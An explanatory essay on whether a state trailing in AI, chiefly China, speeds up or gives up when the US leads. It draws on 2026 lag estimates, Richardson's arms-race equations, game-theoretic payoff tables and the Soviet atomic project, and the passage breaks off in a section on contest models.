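# How a trailing state responds to a rival's lead in AI

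## What a lead in AI is and how a rival can respond to it

A lead in artificial intelligence is the gap in capability between one side's best AI systems and another's. Analysts usually measure it as the number of months the side behind will take to match the leader's current systems. Between countries, the leader is the state whose developers have the most capable systems, and the trailing state is a rival whose developers are behind. In 2026 the leader is the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most debate about trailing states centres on China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai build the country's strongest models. Companies do most of the building in both countries, so a state's "effort" means the money, chips and people that its government and developers together commit, and the risks they accept.

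A trailing state may give up, hurry, carry on as it would have anyway, or try to stop the leader. People who want to widen the American lead, for instance by restricting chip exports, need to know whether a wider gap would make China give up or try harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the size of the lead limits how far the leader can slow down, so people who want to slow AI development need to know how China would use the time a slowdown gave it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the policy research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown, and none of them had a clear answer.

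### Counting the lag in months

Analysts usually calculate a trailing model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which the leading side had a model that scored at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June 2026 on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

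Much of the published work compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and collects its newer findings on its *Open-weight models* page. Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July.

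| Published | By | Comparison | Lag | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against public US models, five domains | about 8 months | models that developers keep in-house |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | best open-weight against best closed models, on the ECI | 4 months on average | the developers' nationality |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | 4 to 7 months | anything but cyber skills |
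| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against US models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | later Chinese models |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | open against closed models on furniture assembly | about 7 months | anything but visual and spatial reasoning |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models | 6 to 7 months | anything but cyber skills |

Epoch AI's 4-month figure, up from 3 months in October 2025, is for open-weight models, not specifically Chinese ones. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The figure was still a reasonable proxy for the national gap in spring 2026, because the strongest open-weight model in Epoch's table was Chinese. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. The score is imprecise, however. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs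 from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the network tests as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers these tests weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also says it probably underrates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

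Nobody can measure a lag until the trailing side has matched the leader's earlier performance, so all these figures show how long the last gap took to close, not the length of the current one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

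### Why the figures differ

The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, though DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of roughly 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that it keeps private, put the lag at eight months. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another.

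The unit matters too, and CAISI's method shows why. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Under this formula, a given gap in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a gap of 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99 per cent of the time, a difference of nine percentage points. If V4 Pro solves a task only 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 per cent of the time. CAISI's results roughly fit this pattern, with V4 Pro at most three percentage points behind on three mathematics tests and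 more than thirty behind on PortBench and on a private set of abstract puzzles.

A percentage gap on a single leaderboard is therefore a poor measure of how many months one country trails another. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind. The estimate is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index put the difference at 2.7 per cent in March, and the university judged that the gap had "effectively closed". Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same test had been rising, and scores rise slowly near the top of a test.

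Leaderboard rankings are an even worse measure of a lead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on the model's leaderboard rankings. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted, because American firms had released new models. The Decoder reported that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

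The most recent report, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, suggests that China's lag of three to six months could grow to nine, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, more difficult. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast. The article also gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, against 60 and 51 in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the scores don't show that the lead doubled. A lag of about six months, give or take two, best fits the independent tests of 2026.

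Beijing may believe the US lead in AI is less than half as long as Washington believes it is. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, puts the lead at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The difference matters because a trailing state responds to the lead it believes its rival has.

The lead is much larger when measured by computing power than by any of these tests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used about an eleventh as many, 5.8 × 10²⁴, to train Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two ECI points of it. A developer who trains later can use better methods and learn from what the leader has shown to work (economists call this a spillover). Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and both estimates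 cover only training, not the experiments before it or the chips that serve users afterwards.

The gap is larger still when measured by spending. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, according to AI Index figures reported by Business Today. The Index warns that this probably understates Chinese spending, since much of the money there comes through state-backed funds. Other inputs, such as electricity, seem to favour China, which generates about twice as much power as the United States. Qian argues that we can learn little about the frontier from this, because Chinese developers are held back by a shortage of advanced chips and memory, which power cannot replace. Inputs are a poor measure of the current gap, though they affect whether the trailing side can keep it from widening.

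### Halting, accelerating, carrying on, abstaining

Halting means the trailing state cuts or ends its effort because of the lead. Catch-up acceleration means it spends more, or takes more risk, because of the lead. The state is unaffected if its effort is what it would have been without the lead. A state abstains if it does not compete for the most capable systems, whatever its reason, so a country that never had the money to build them abstains but does not halt.

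It is hard to show that a state did something "because of the lead". This requires comparing what the state does with what it would have done if its developers had been level with the leader's. The comparison is with a state that is level with its rival because a state with no rival might spend less than one that is level or behind. Nobody can observe what the state would have done, and a rise in spending does not reveal it. Suppose a rival pulls ahead at the end of year 1 and the trailing state's AI spending then follows the top row of this invented example.

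| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Effect of the lead by year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | |
| Without the lead, case A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 11 more: acceleration |
| Without the lead, case B | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | none: unaffected |
| Without the lead, case C | 10 | 16 | 26 | 41 | 13 less: a partial halt |

The top row, in which spending almost triples, is compatible with all three cases. Case C requires only that the technology is becoming more profitable everywhere, so that even a discouraged state spends more each year. China's growing AI budgets could likewise fit any of the three cases.

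An analyst can narrow the range by looking for a break in the trend just after the leader makes an unexpected advance, comparing the trailing state with a similar country outside the rivalry, or reading the records in which officials give their reasons. All of these methods are imperfect. An advance by the leader shows the trailing state that it is behind, but it also shows everyone that the technology works, so a jump in spending the month after may be a response to the proof that the technology works rather than to the rival's lead. Spending figures also miss the other form of acceleration, in which a developer keeps its budget the same but skips safety tests.

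### Two meanings of deterrence

To deter someone is to keep them from acting by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. Writers on AI rivalry use the word in two opposite ways. In one, the leader's advantage deters the trailing state from racing, because the trailing state sees little chance of winning. In the other, the trailing state deters the leader by threatening sabotage or attack if the leader keeps working towards systems that would let it dominate everyone else. A large lead might discourage a rival from racing but also give it more reason to make threats, since it has no hope of catching up. Using "halting" for a rival that gives up and "deterrence" only for threats avoids confusing the two.

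### Best response and equilibrium

What the trailing state gains from chasing depends partly on what the leader does, and the leader's gains depend partly on what the trailing state does. In game theory, a best response is the choice that gives one side its highest payoff, given what the other side does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Each cell in the invented table below gives the leader's payoff and then the trailing state's, and higher is better.

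| | Trailing state chases | Trailing state halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes on** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader slows down** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |

The trailing state does better by chasing than by halting, whether the leader pushes on (1 against 0) or slows down (3 against 2). The leader does better by pushing on than by slowing down, whether the trailing state chases (2 against 1) or halts (4 against 3). The only equilibrium is therefore the top left cell, where both race and the leader gets 2 and the trailing state 1. Both would prefer the bottom right cell, where the leader slows down, the trailing state halts, and they get 3 and 2, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

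If the lead grows so large that the trailing state's slim chance of catching up no longer justifies chasing a leader who pushes on, its payoff in the top left cell falls from 1 to −1. Its best response to a leader who pushes on is then to halt, so this change alone moves the equilibrium to the top right cell. Most of the disagreement over whether a lead makes a rival give up is about that payoff, which depends on how likely the trailing state is to catch up, how much it values second place, what resources the chase would take and how dangerous the race is. The table also assumes that both governments know the payoffs, which is optimistic when their estimates of the lead range from two months to eight.

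## Why a state that falls behind may speed up

A state that wants only to be safe may still speed up when a rival pulls ahead. Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). No government stands above states to enforce their promises, so each must defend itself, and much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. A navy that protects a country's trade can also blockade its neighbour. The neighbour may trust the present government, but it cannot know what the next one will want, so it builds ships too. Charles Glaser wrote in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this security dilemma explains how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

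Jervis argued that states are more likely to hold back when being exploited would do them little harm and when each expects the other to hold back too. A trailing state that fears for its survival if it halts alone will therefore try to catch up, even if it would much prefer that nobody raced.

### When strength provokes and when weakness invites

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two models of how states respond to a rival's strength. In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear, takes the other's arms as proof of hostile intentions, and arms again. Europe before 1914 is the usual example. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state takes every concession as a sign that it can demand more, as Hitler did after Britain and France gave way to him in 1938. The two models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a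 frightened rival but encourages an ambitious one, while a show of strength restrains an ambitious rival but alarms a frightened one.

Which model fits depends mainly on whether the rival wants to keep what it has or take more. It also depends on what the rival believes about the leader. A contented state that expects an attack will arm as eagerly as an aggressor, so arming reveals little about motive. The rival's behavior when its opponents are weak is better evidence, and so is its willingness to accept limits on both sides that each can check, because a frightened state gains from such limits while a state bent on conquest would give up its chance of winning.

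Jervis argued that technology also affects the security dilemma, which is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A trailing state that wants only security can therefore face four situations, depending on which of these two conditions hold.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | It must match the leader quickly and cannot tell what the leader intends | It cannot tell what the leader intends, but a smaller force will protect it |
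| **Weapons look different** | It can recognise a threat, but defending itself is expensive | It can buy defences without alarming anyone and has little reason to race |

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, turned the spiral into a pair of equations. He began the work while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If *x* is the trailing state's stock of arms and *y* the leader's, then

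dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h.

The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which the trailing state's arms are growing. The term k·y is its reaction to the leader's arms. If k is 0.5, each unit the leader holds makes the trailing state add half a unit a year. The term a·x, which Richardson called fatigue, is how much the expense of the trailing state's existing arms slows that growth. The constant g, for grievance, is positive if the state is dissatisfied for reasons unrelated to arms, such as a treaty it resents, and negative if it is content. The leader has its own reaction l, fatigue b and grievance h.

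The race settles down if

a·b > k·l,

which means that fatigue on the two sides outweighs their reactions to each other. Suppose that a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10. Both sides then settle at 20 units. If the leader becomes more ambitious and h rises to 25, the leader ends up with 40 units and the trailing state with 30. The trailing state has increased its arms by half although its own grievance has not changed. This is catch-up acceleration in its simplest form.

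If k·l is larger than a·b, the equations put no limit on an arms race, and even two contented states can end up in one. Let a and b be 1, k and l be 1.2, and g and h be −2, so that neither side has a grievance. If both hold fewer than 10 units, they disarm. If both hold more than 10, each reacts to the other faster than fatigue can restrain it, and their arms grow without limit. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness, the k and l in his equations, for aggressive intent. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, points out that disarmament does not last if both sides remain dissatisfied. Their arms, x and y, are zero, but their grievances, g and h, are still positive, so both start building again.

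The trailing state may react to the gap between the two stocks instead of the leader's whole stock. Richardson called this rivalry, and it changes the trailing state's equation to

dx/dt = K·(y − x) − a·x + g,

with a matching change for the leader. Suppose that a and b are 0.5, g is 10 and h is 40. If neither side cared about the gap, they would settle at 20 and 80. If K and its twin L are both 1, they settle at 44 and 56. The trailing state more than doubles its arms and the leader relaxes because it is ahead. A race of this kind always settles, whatever the values of K and L. Richardson therefore thought that rivalry could not be the whole story, since real arms races do run away.

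A state may also react to how fast its rival is building. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) modeled the case where each side responds only to the other's latest increase. If each adds less than one unit for every unit the other adds, both eventually return to the level they would have chosen without the rivalry. The trailing state then responds to a sudden advance by the leader with a burst of effort that fades, whereas in Richardson's original model it keeps up the extra effort for as long as the leader keeps the extra arms.

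### When the leader is too strong to chase

In all of these versions a bigger lead produces a bigger reaction. That cannot be true of every lead, because governments also arm to intimidate their enemies, and sometimes they succeed. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) returned to a version of his equations, first published in 1939, that allows a state to submit. Writing two years after the first Soviet atomic test, he counted three great arms races in history, too few for useful statistics. Two had ended in world wars and the third was still going on.

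In this version the reaction term k·y becomes

k·y·[1 − s(y − x)],

where s measures submissiveness, or how easily the rival's superiority intimidates the state. Take a trailing state with 40 units of arms, k equal to 1 and s equal to 0.01.

| Leader's arms | Lead | Reaction without submissiveness | Reaction with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 48 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 49 |
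| 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 140 | 100 | 140 | 0 |

The reaction rises until the leader has 70 units and then falls. When the leader has 100 units, the reaction is back to 40, the same as if the two sides were level. A lead of less than 60 units therefore makes this state speed up, and a larger one makes it slow down. At 140 units the state stops reacting, and above 140 the term is negative, so the leader's arms push the state towards disarming.

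The turning point depends on s. If s is 0.002 instead of 0.01, the reaction to a leader with 100 units is 88, more than twice what it would be at parity, and it peaks when the leader has 270 units. The same lead can therefore make one state speed up and leave another's effort unchanged. Richardson called it a caricature to treat large groups as if they followed fixed equations, and the formula is best read as a reason to expect a turning point somewhere, not as a way to find it.

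### Complements and substitutes

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists have studied what governments should do when they do stop to think. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) and *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) analyse states that choose between a hawkish action, such as arming, and a dovish one. The two sides' efforts are strategic complements if a build-up by one raises the level of effort that is best for the other, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that level.

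A simple version of the game shows what decides between them. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A state that arms against a rival that holds back gets B, which may be positive or negative. If both arm, each loses an additional C, because a clash is more likely and more destructive. A state that holds back while its rival arms loses D.

Suppose arming gains a state B if its rival holds back. If both arm, the confrontation does the state additional harm C, and if only the rival arms, the state suffers harm D. Against a rival that arms, the state therefore gets B − C by arming and −D by not arming, so arming gains it B − C + D. The rival's decision to arm changes the value of arming by D − C. The two states' efforts are complements if D is greater than C, because the rival's arming then gives the state more reason to arm, and substitutes if C is greater.

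If B is −2, C is 1 and D is 6, the state arms only if its rival does, since it then loses 3 by arming instead of 6 by not arming. If B is 2, C is 6 and D is 3, the state arms only if its rival does not. It would like the advantage, but once the rival has armed, it would lose 4 by arming too and only 3 by not arming.

When efforts are complements, a small chance that a rival is hostile can lead many peaceful governments to arm. If C is still 1, D is still 6, and one government in five is so hostile that it would arm in any circumstances, the risk of being unarmed against an armed rival makes arming worth 1 more to a peaceful government. A government that would lose 0.9 by arming against an unarmed rival therefore arms as a precaution. Its rival knows this and puts the risk higher than one in five, which leads governments that are still more peaceful to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström showed that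 this process can end with almost everyone armed, and that talks can prevent it in some cases, even if neither side can verify what the other says.

For Richardson's submissive state, the leader's arms are a complement to its own up to a lead of 70 units and a substitute beyond that. A large lead can also reduce effort because a competitor with little chance of winning has little reason to try, as the next section discusses.

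### What the statistics have found

Richardson tested his equations on the arms race before the First World War. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and plotted each annual increase against the average of the two years' totals. If the equations were right, the four points should lie on a straight line, and they did almost exactly. The increase was £5.6 million when the total averaged £202 million, and £50.3 million when it averaged £264 million. The line reaches zero increase at a total of about £195 million, so on Richardson's reading a slightly smaller total in 1909 would have led to falling budgets instead of an arms race.

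Four data points are not many, and adding the budgets together hides who was reacting to whom. The French and Russian budgets grew by 45 per cent over the period, and the German and Austro-Hungarian budgets by 46 per cent. The two alliances may have been reacting to each other, but Smith notes that steady exponential growth can equally come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, or from both sides responding to a third party.

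Later researchers usually ask whether a country's military spending in one year depends on its rival's spending in earlier years, after allowing for the country's own past spending and the size of its economy. According to Smith, most surveys of these studies find only limited evidence of a stable reaction between rivals.

Whether the United States and the Soviet Union seem to have reacted to each other's missile building depends on what the researcher measures. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union overtook it within about three years and had roughly 1,600 by the mid-1970s. A researcher who counted missiles would conclude that the Soviet Union caught up and the United States did not react. But the United States was also putting several warheads on each missile, so a researcher who counted warheads would find both sides building.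 Spending is also hard to use as a measure, because Moscow's published defence budget was not credible. Researchers relied on American estimates instead, and in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Most of the increase came from revising what it thought Soviet weapons cost, not from finding more weapons.

Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If he was right, the Soviet arms effort by then hardly depended on the American one, although the Soviet Union had sped up in response to the United States thirty years before.

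The rivalry between India and Pakistan fits Richardson's account better. Smith reports evidence that each country's military budget, adjusted for inflation, responded to the other's in a fairly stable way from 1962 to 1997. This pattern seems to have broken down afterward, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Once each could retaliate with nuclear weapons, matching the other's conventional forces may have mattered less. That explanation is plausible, but 36 annual figures followed by a single break cannot confirm it.

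Beckmann and colleagues tested the equations on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, using a database of political events coded from news reports. One of the model's important predictions failed, and many of their computer simulations of a three-party version never settled down. They concluded that the equations are of limited use for describing how conflicts escalate. Smith replies that they take the equations very literally, whereas others use the name for any process of action and reaction. His reading is easier to defend but makes the theory hard to refute. A researcher can choose among budgets, shares of national income and warhead counts, try different time lags, and stop when the results agree with what he already believed. The choice of exchange rate can also change the result.

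Another problem would remain even with more data. A government that foresees its rival's build-up will start its own at the same time, so the two budgets rise together. A test for a delayed response will then find none, even though each side is arming because of the other. The statistics therefore do not establish whether falling behind usually makes a state speed up. Records of what leaders knew and ordered are more informative, and the Soviet atomic project left many of them.

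### The Soviet atomic project, 1942–1949

Writers on AI often cite the Soviet atomic bomb as proof that a lead provokes a race. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that if the United States started a project to build AI that could let it dominate every rival (a "decisive strategic advantage"), China might start a similar one. Mateusz's precedents include the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Mateusz says caused the Soviet Union to develop nuclear weapons. But the Soviet project began almost three years before Hiroshima, so the bombings can explain only part of it.

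Intelligence reports prompted the Soviet Union to start its atomic bomb project. Soviet physicists had studied nuclear chain reactions before Germany invaded in June 1941, but the invasion ended most of that work. That autumn, Soviet agents in London obtained a secret British report which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which suggested that the subject had become secret. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume work, and in early 1943 it put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. Kurchatov also learned from the stolen documents that plutonium, which a reactor can produce, was an alternative to the rare form of uranium that only enormous plants could separate.

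The reports brought him few resources. In spring 1944 his laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff, while the Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people. In September he complained to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, about the slow progress. Soviet leaders had known for years that they were behind and had responded with a small research programme. They were fighting for survival against Germany, they did not entirely trust their spies, and nobody had yet shown that a bomb would work.

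The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic project after the bombing of Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria with almost unlimited power to requisition people and materials. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheap solutions. The CIA estimated that by 1950 the project employed more than 300,000 people, most of them in mining.

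The Soviet speed-up in 1945 looks like the sharp break in trend that an analyst would want to see, but three things had happened within a few months. The United States had shown that it had the bomb and would use it, everyone had learned that the bomb worked, and the end of the war had freed labour and industry for other purposes. Britain is a useful comparison because it was an American ally and had no reason to fear an American attack. In January 1947 its government secretly decided to build a bomb too, partly for status and partly to avoid depending on Washington, which had cut off nuclear cooperation the year before. Evidently, seeing that the weapon worked was enough to make some states want their own, whether or not the leading state was hostile. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.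 Fear of the United States is one explanation for the greater Soviet hurry, but the two countries' economies and governments were too different for it to be the only one.

Much of the speed came from choices Stalin made at home. He put the project ahead of rebuilding a ruined country, even during the famine of 1946–47, and used prisoners to dig mines and build plants. Soviet teams searched occupied Germany for uranium and brought back more than a hundred tonnes, which eased the project's worst shortage. Although Soviet designers had ideas of their own, the leadership chose to copy the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from the Los Alamos laboratory. They tested the copy on 29 August 1949. A lighter and more powerful Soviet design followed in 1951.

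David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, it would have had a bomb by 1950 or 1951 without stolen designs. Espionage made the project faster and cheaper, but the Soviet Union would have pursued a bomb without it after the American bombings of August 1945.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, less than most American officials had expected. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The United States also gained less from its monopoly than it might have, because it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army in Europe remained a counterweight. A second country with the bomb could expect to cancel much of the first one's advantage, so it was worth coming second. That condition is easy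 to overlook when applying the case to other technologies.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

Several features of the atomic race recur in AI. A leader's success still shows everyone else what they can build. Published methods and distillation of the leader's models make it cheaper to follow, much as Soviet spying did. Defensive AI is also hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an intelligence service break into someone else's. A trailing state that sees the leader's cyber scores rise learns what the leader can do but not what it intends, and the security dilemma is most severe under that uncertainty.

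Mateusz's warning about an American crash programme follows the spiral model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In early 2025 Mateusz found little sign that China's leaders wanted such a system to dominate the world; they seemed more interested in particular uses of AI. If so, an American programme might have created the race that its supporters said was already under way. This argument depends on its reading of Chinese aims, and a later section covers the evidence on those, including China's own plans.

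The analogy fits less well because companies build China's AI models. Stalin could multiply the Soviet effort by decree, and nobody else in the country was making atomic bombs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with one another for customers and engineers, and they would try to build better models even if Beijing felt safe. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas argued that governments' arms programmes are driven mostly by domestic factors and little by the rival. Smith cites him as a critic of Richardson, and the objection applies more strongly to an industry that sells to the public. A government can still add to its companies' efforts with subsidies, chips or orders to cooperate, but only that additional effort can count as the state's reaction to the lead.

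AI's civilian value can also weaken the fatigue that slows a race in Richardson's model. A battleship earns nothing, so each new one makes the next harder to afford, whereas AI models bring in revenue and may make the whole economy more productive. If fatigue is low, a race can run away even when the two sides react only weakly to each other. With the fatigue coefficients a and b at 0.1, reaction coefficients of 0.15 are enough, because 0.15 × 0.15 is more than 0.1 × 0.1. If AI more than pays for itself, fatigue turns negative and both sides expand even without rivalry. Rapid AI growth in both countries is therefore much weaker evidence of fear than a naval race would be. A state would also give up more by halting AI than by halting nuclear weapons, since it would lose commercial benefits as well as military ones.

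Richardson's equations also assume that a unit of effort is worth about the same whether a state is ahead or behind. Smith reports an objection from the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that some military technologies bring increasing returns, so the side that is ahead gets more from each further investment. The weaker side then has reason to look for a different kind of weapon. AI would fit their description if the best systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. A trailing state might then respond to a growing lead with sabotage or some other threat instead of a larger training run.

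Finally, AI capability is harder to measure than naval strength, which an attaché could estimate by counting hulls in a shipyard. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from two to eight months, and the tests behind them leave out models that companies keep in-house. A government may therefore react to a dramatic release while missing a larger advance that a laboratory has kept private. Outside observers also have trouble judging the response, because a state's progress may not reflect its ambition. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so their models might improve slowly however much Beijing wanted to catch up, and a growing gap would not show that the American lead had discouraged Beijing.

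## When a large lead makes a rival give up

Some supporters of a longer American lead expect it to end the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a lead of about two years in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argued that Washington should offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate because its leaders will "know they won't win".

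He does not expect a lead to discourage China before then. He thinks that once Beijing takes advanced AI seriously, it will make an extraordinary effort to catch up, by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States can and by stealing American algorithms. He also fears that China might try to sabotage Western projects if it faced certain defeat, which is one reason he proposes offering it a deal. He expects China to give in only near the end of the race, and only if it is offered a deal as well as being behind.

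Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It describes a possible future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington has cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad and on distillation. Such a lead would give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. China falls behind in this scenario because it lacks chips, but it keeps developing AI and matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

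In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state can get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. A country whose AI has reached level 30 on some capability scale might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a wide gap, which the trailing state can narrow by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can keep out the best-resourced governments, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A desperate rival could also attack the leader's data centres. AI that rapidly improves itself might open a wide gap anyway, but they think it would also raise the chance that no government stays in control. They do not regard any of these points as conclusive.

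They also argue that pursuing such a lead makes the rival more likely to race, since it persuades the rival that it will be dominated if it doesn't. To show how this changes the incentives, they revise two payoffs in a standard prisoner's dilemma. They lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and lower the payoff to racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not achieve domination.

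| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Racing is now only as good as holding back if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races. On these numbers, a government that sees even a small chance of its rival racing should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they rely on agreements and threats to change what the rival does. Their table also treats the two sides as equals, so it cannot show how a lead affects the trailing state's incentives.

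### Discouragement in a contest

Economists study how a disadvantage affects effort by modelling contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and the loser gets nothing back. In the simplest contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100, the trailing state supplies x units of effort at a cost of c each, and the leader supplies y, the trailing state can expect to gain

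100·x/(x + y) − c·x.

It should add effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens when

100·y/(x + y)² = c.

If a unit costs both sides 1, each supplies 25 units and has an even chance of winning. If the follower instead has to pay 3 per unit, perhaps because it cannot buy the best chips, it supplies 6.25 units and the leader 18.75, so the follower's chance of winning falls to a quarter.

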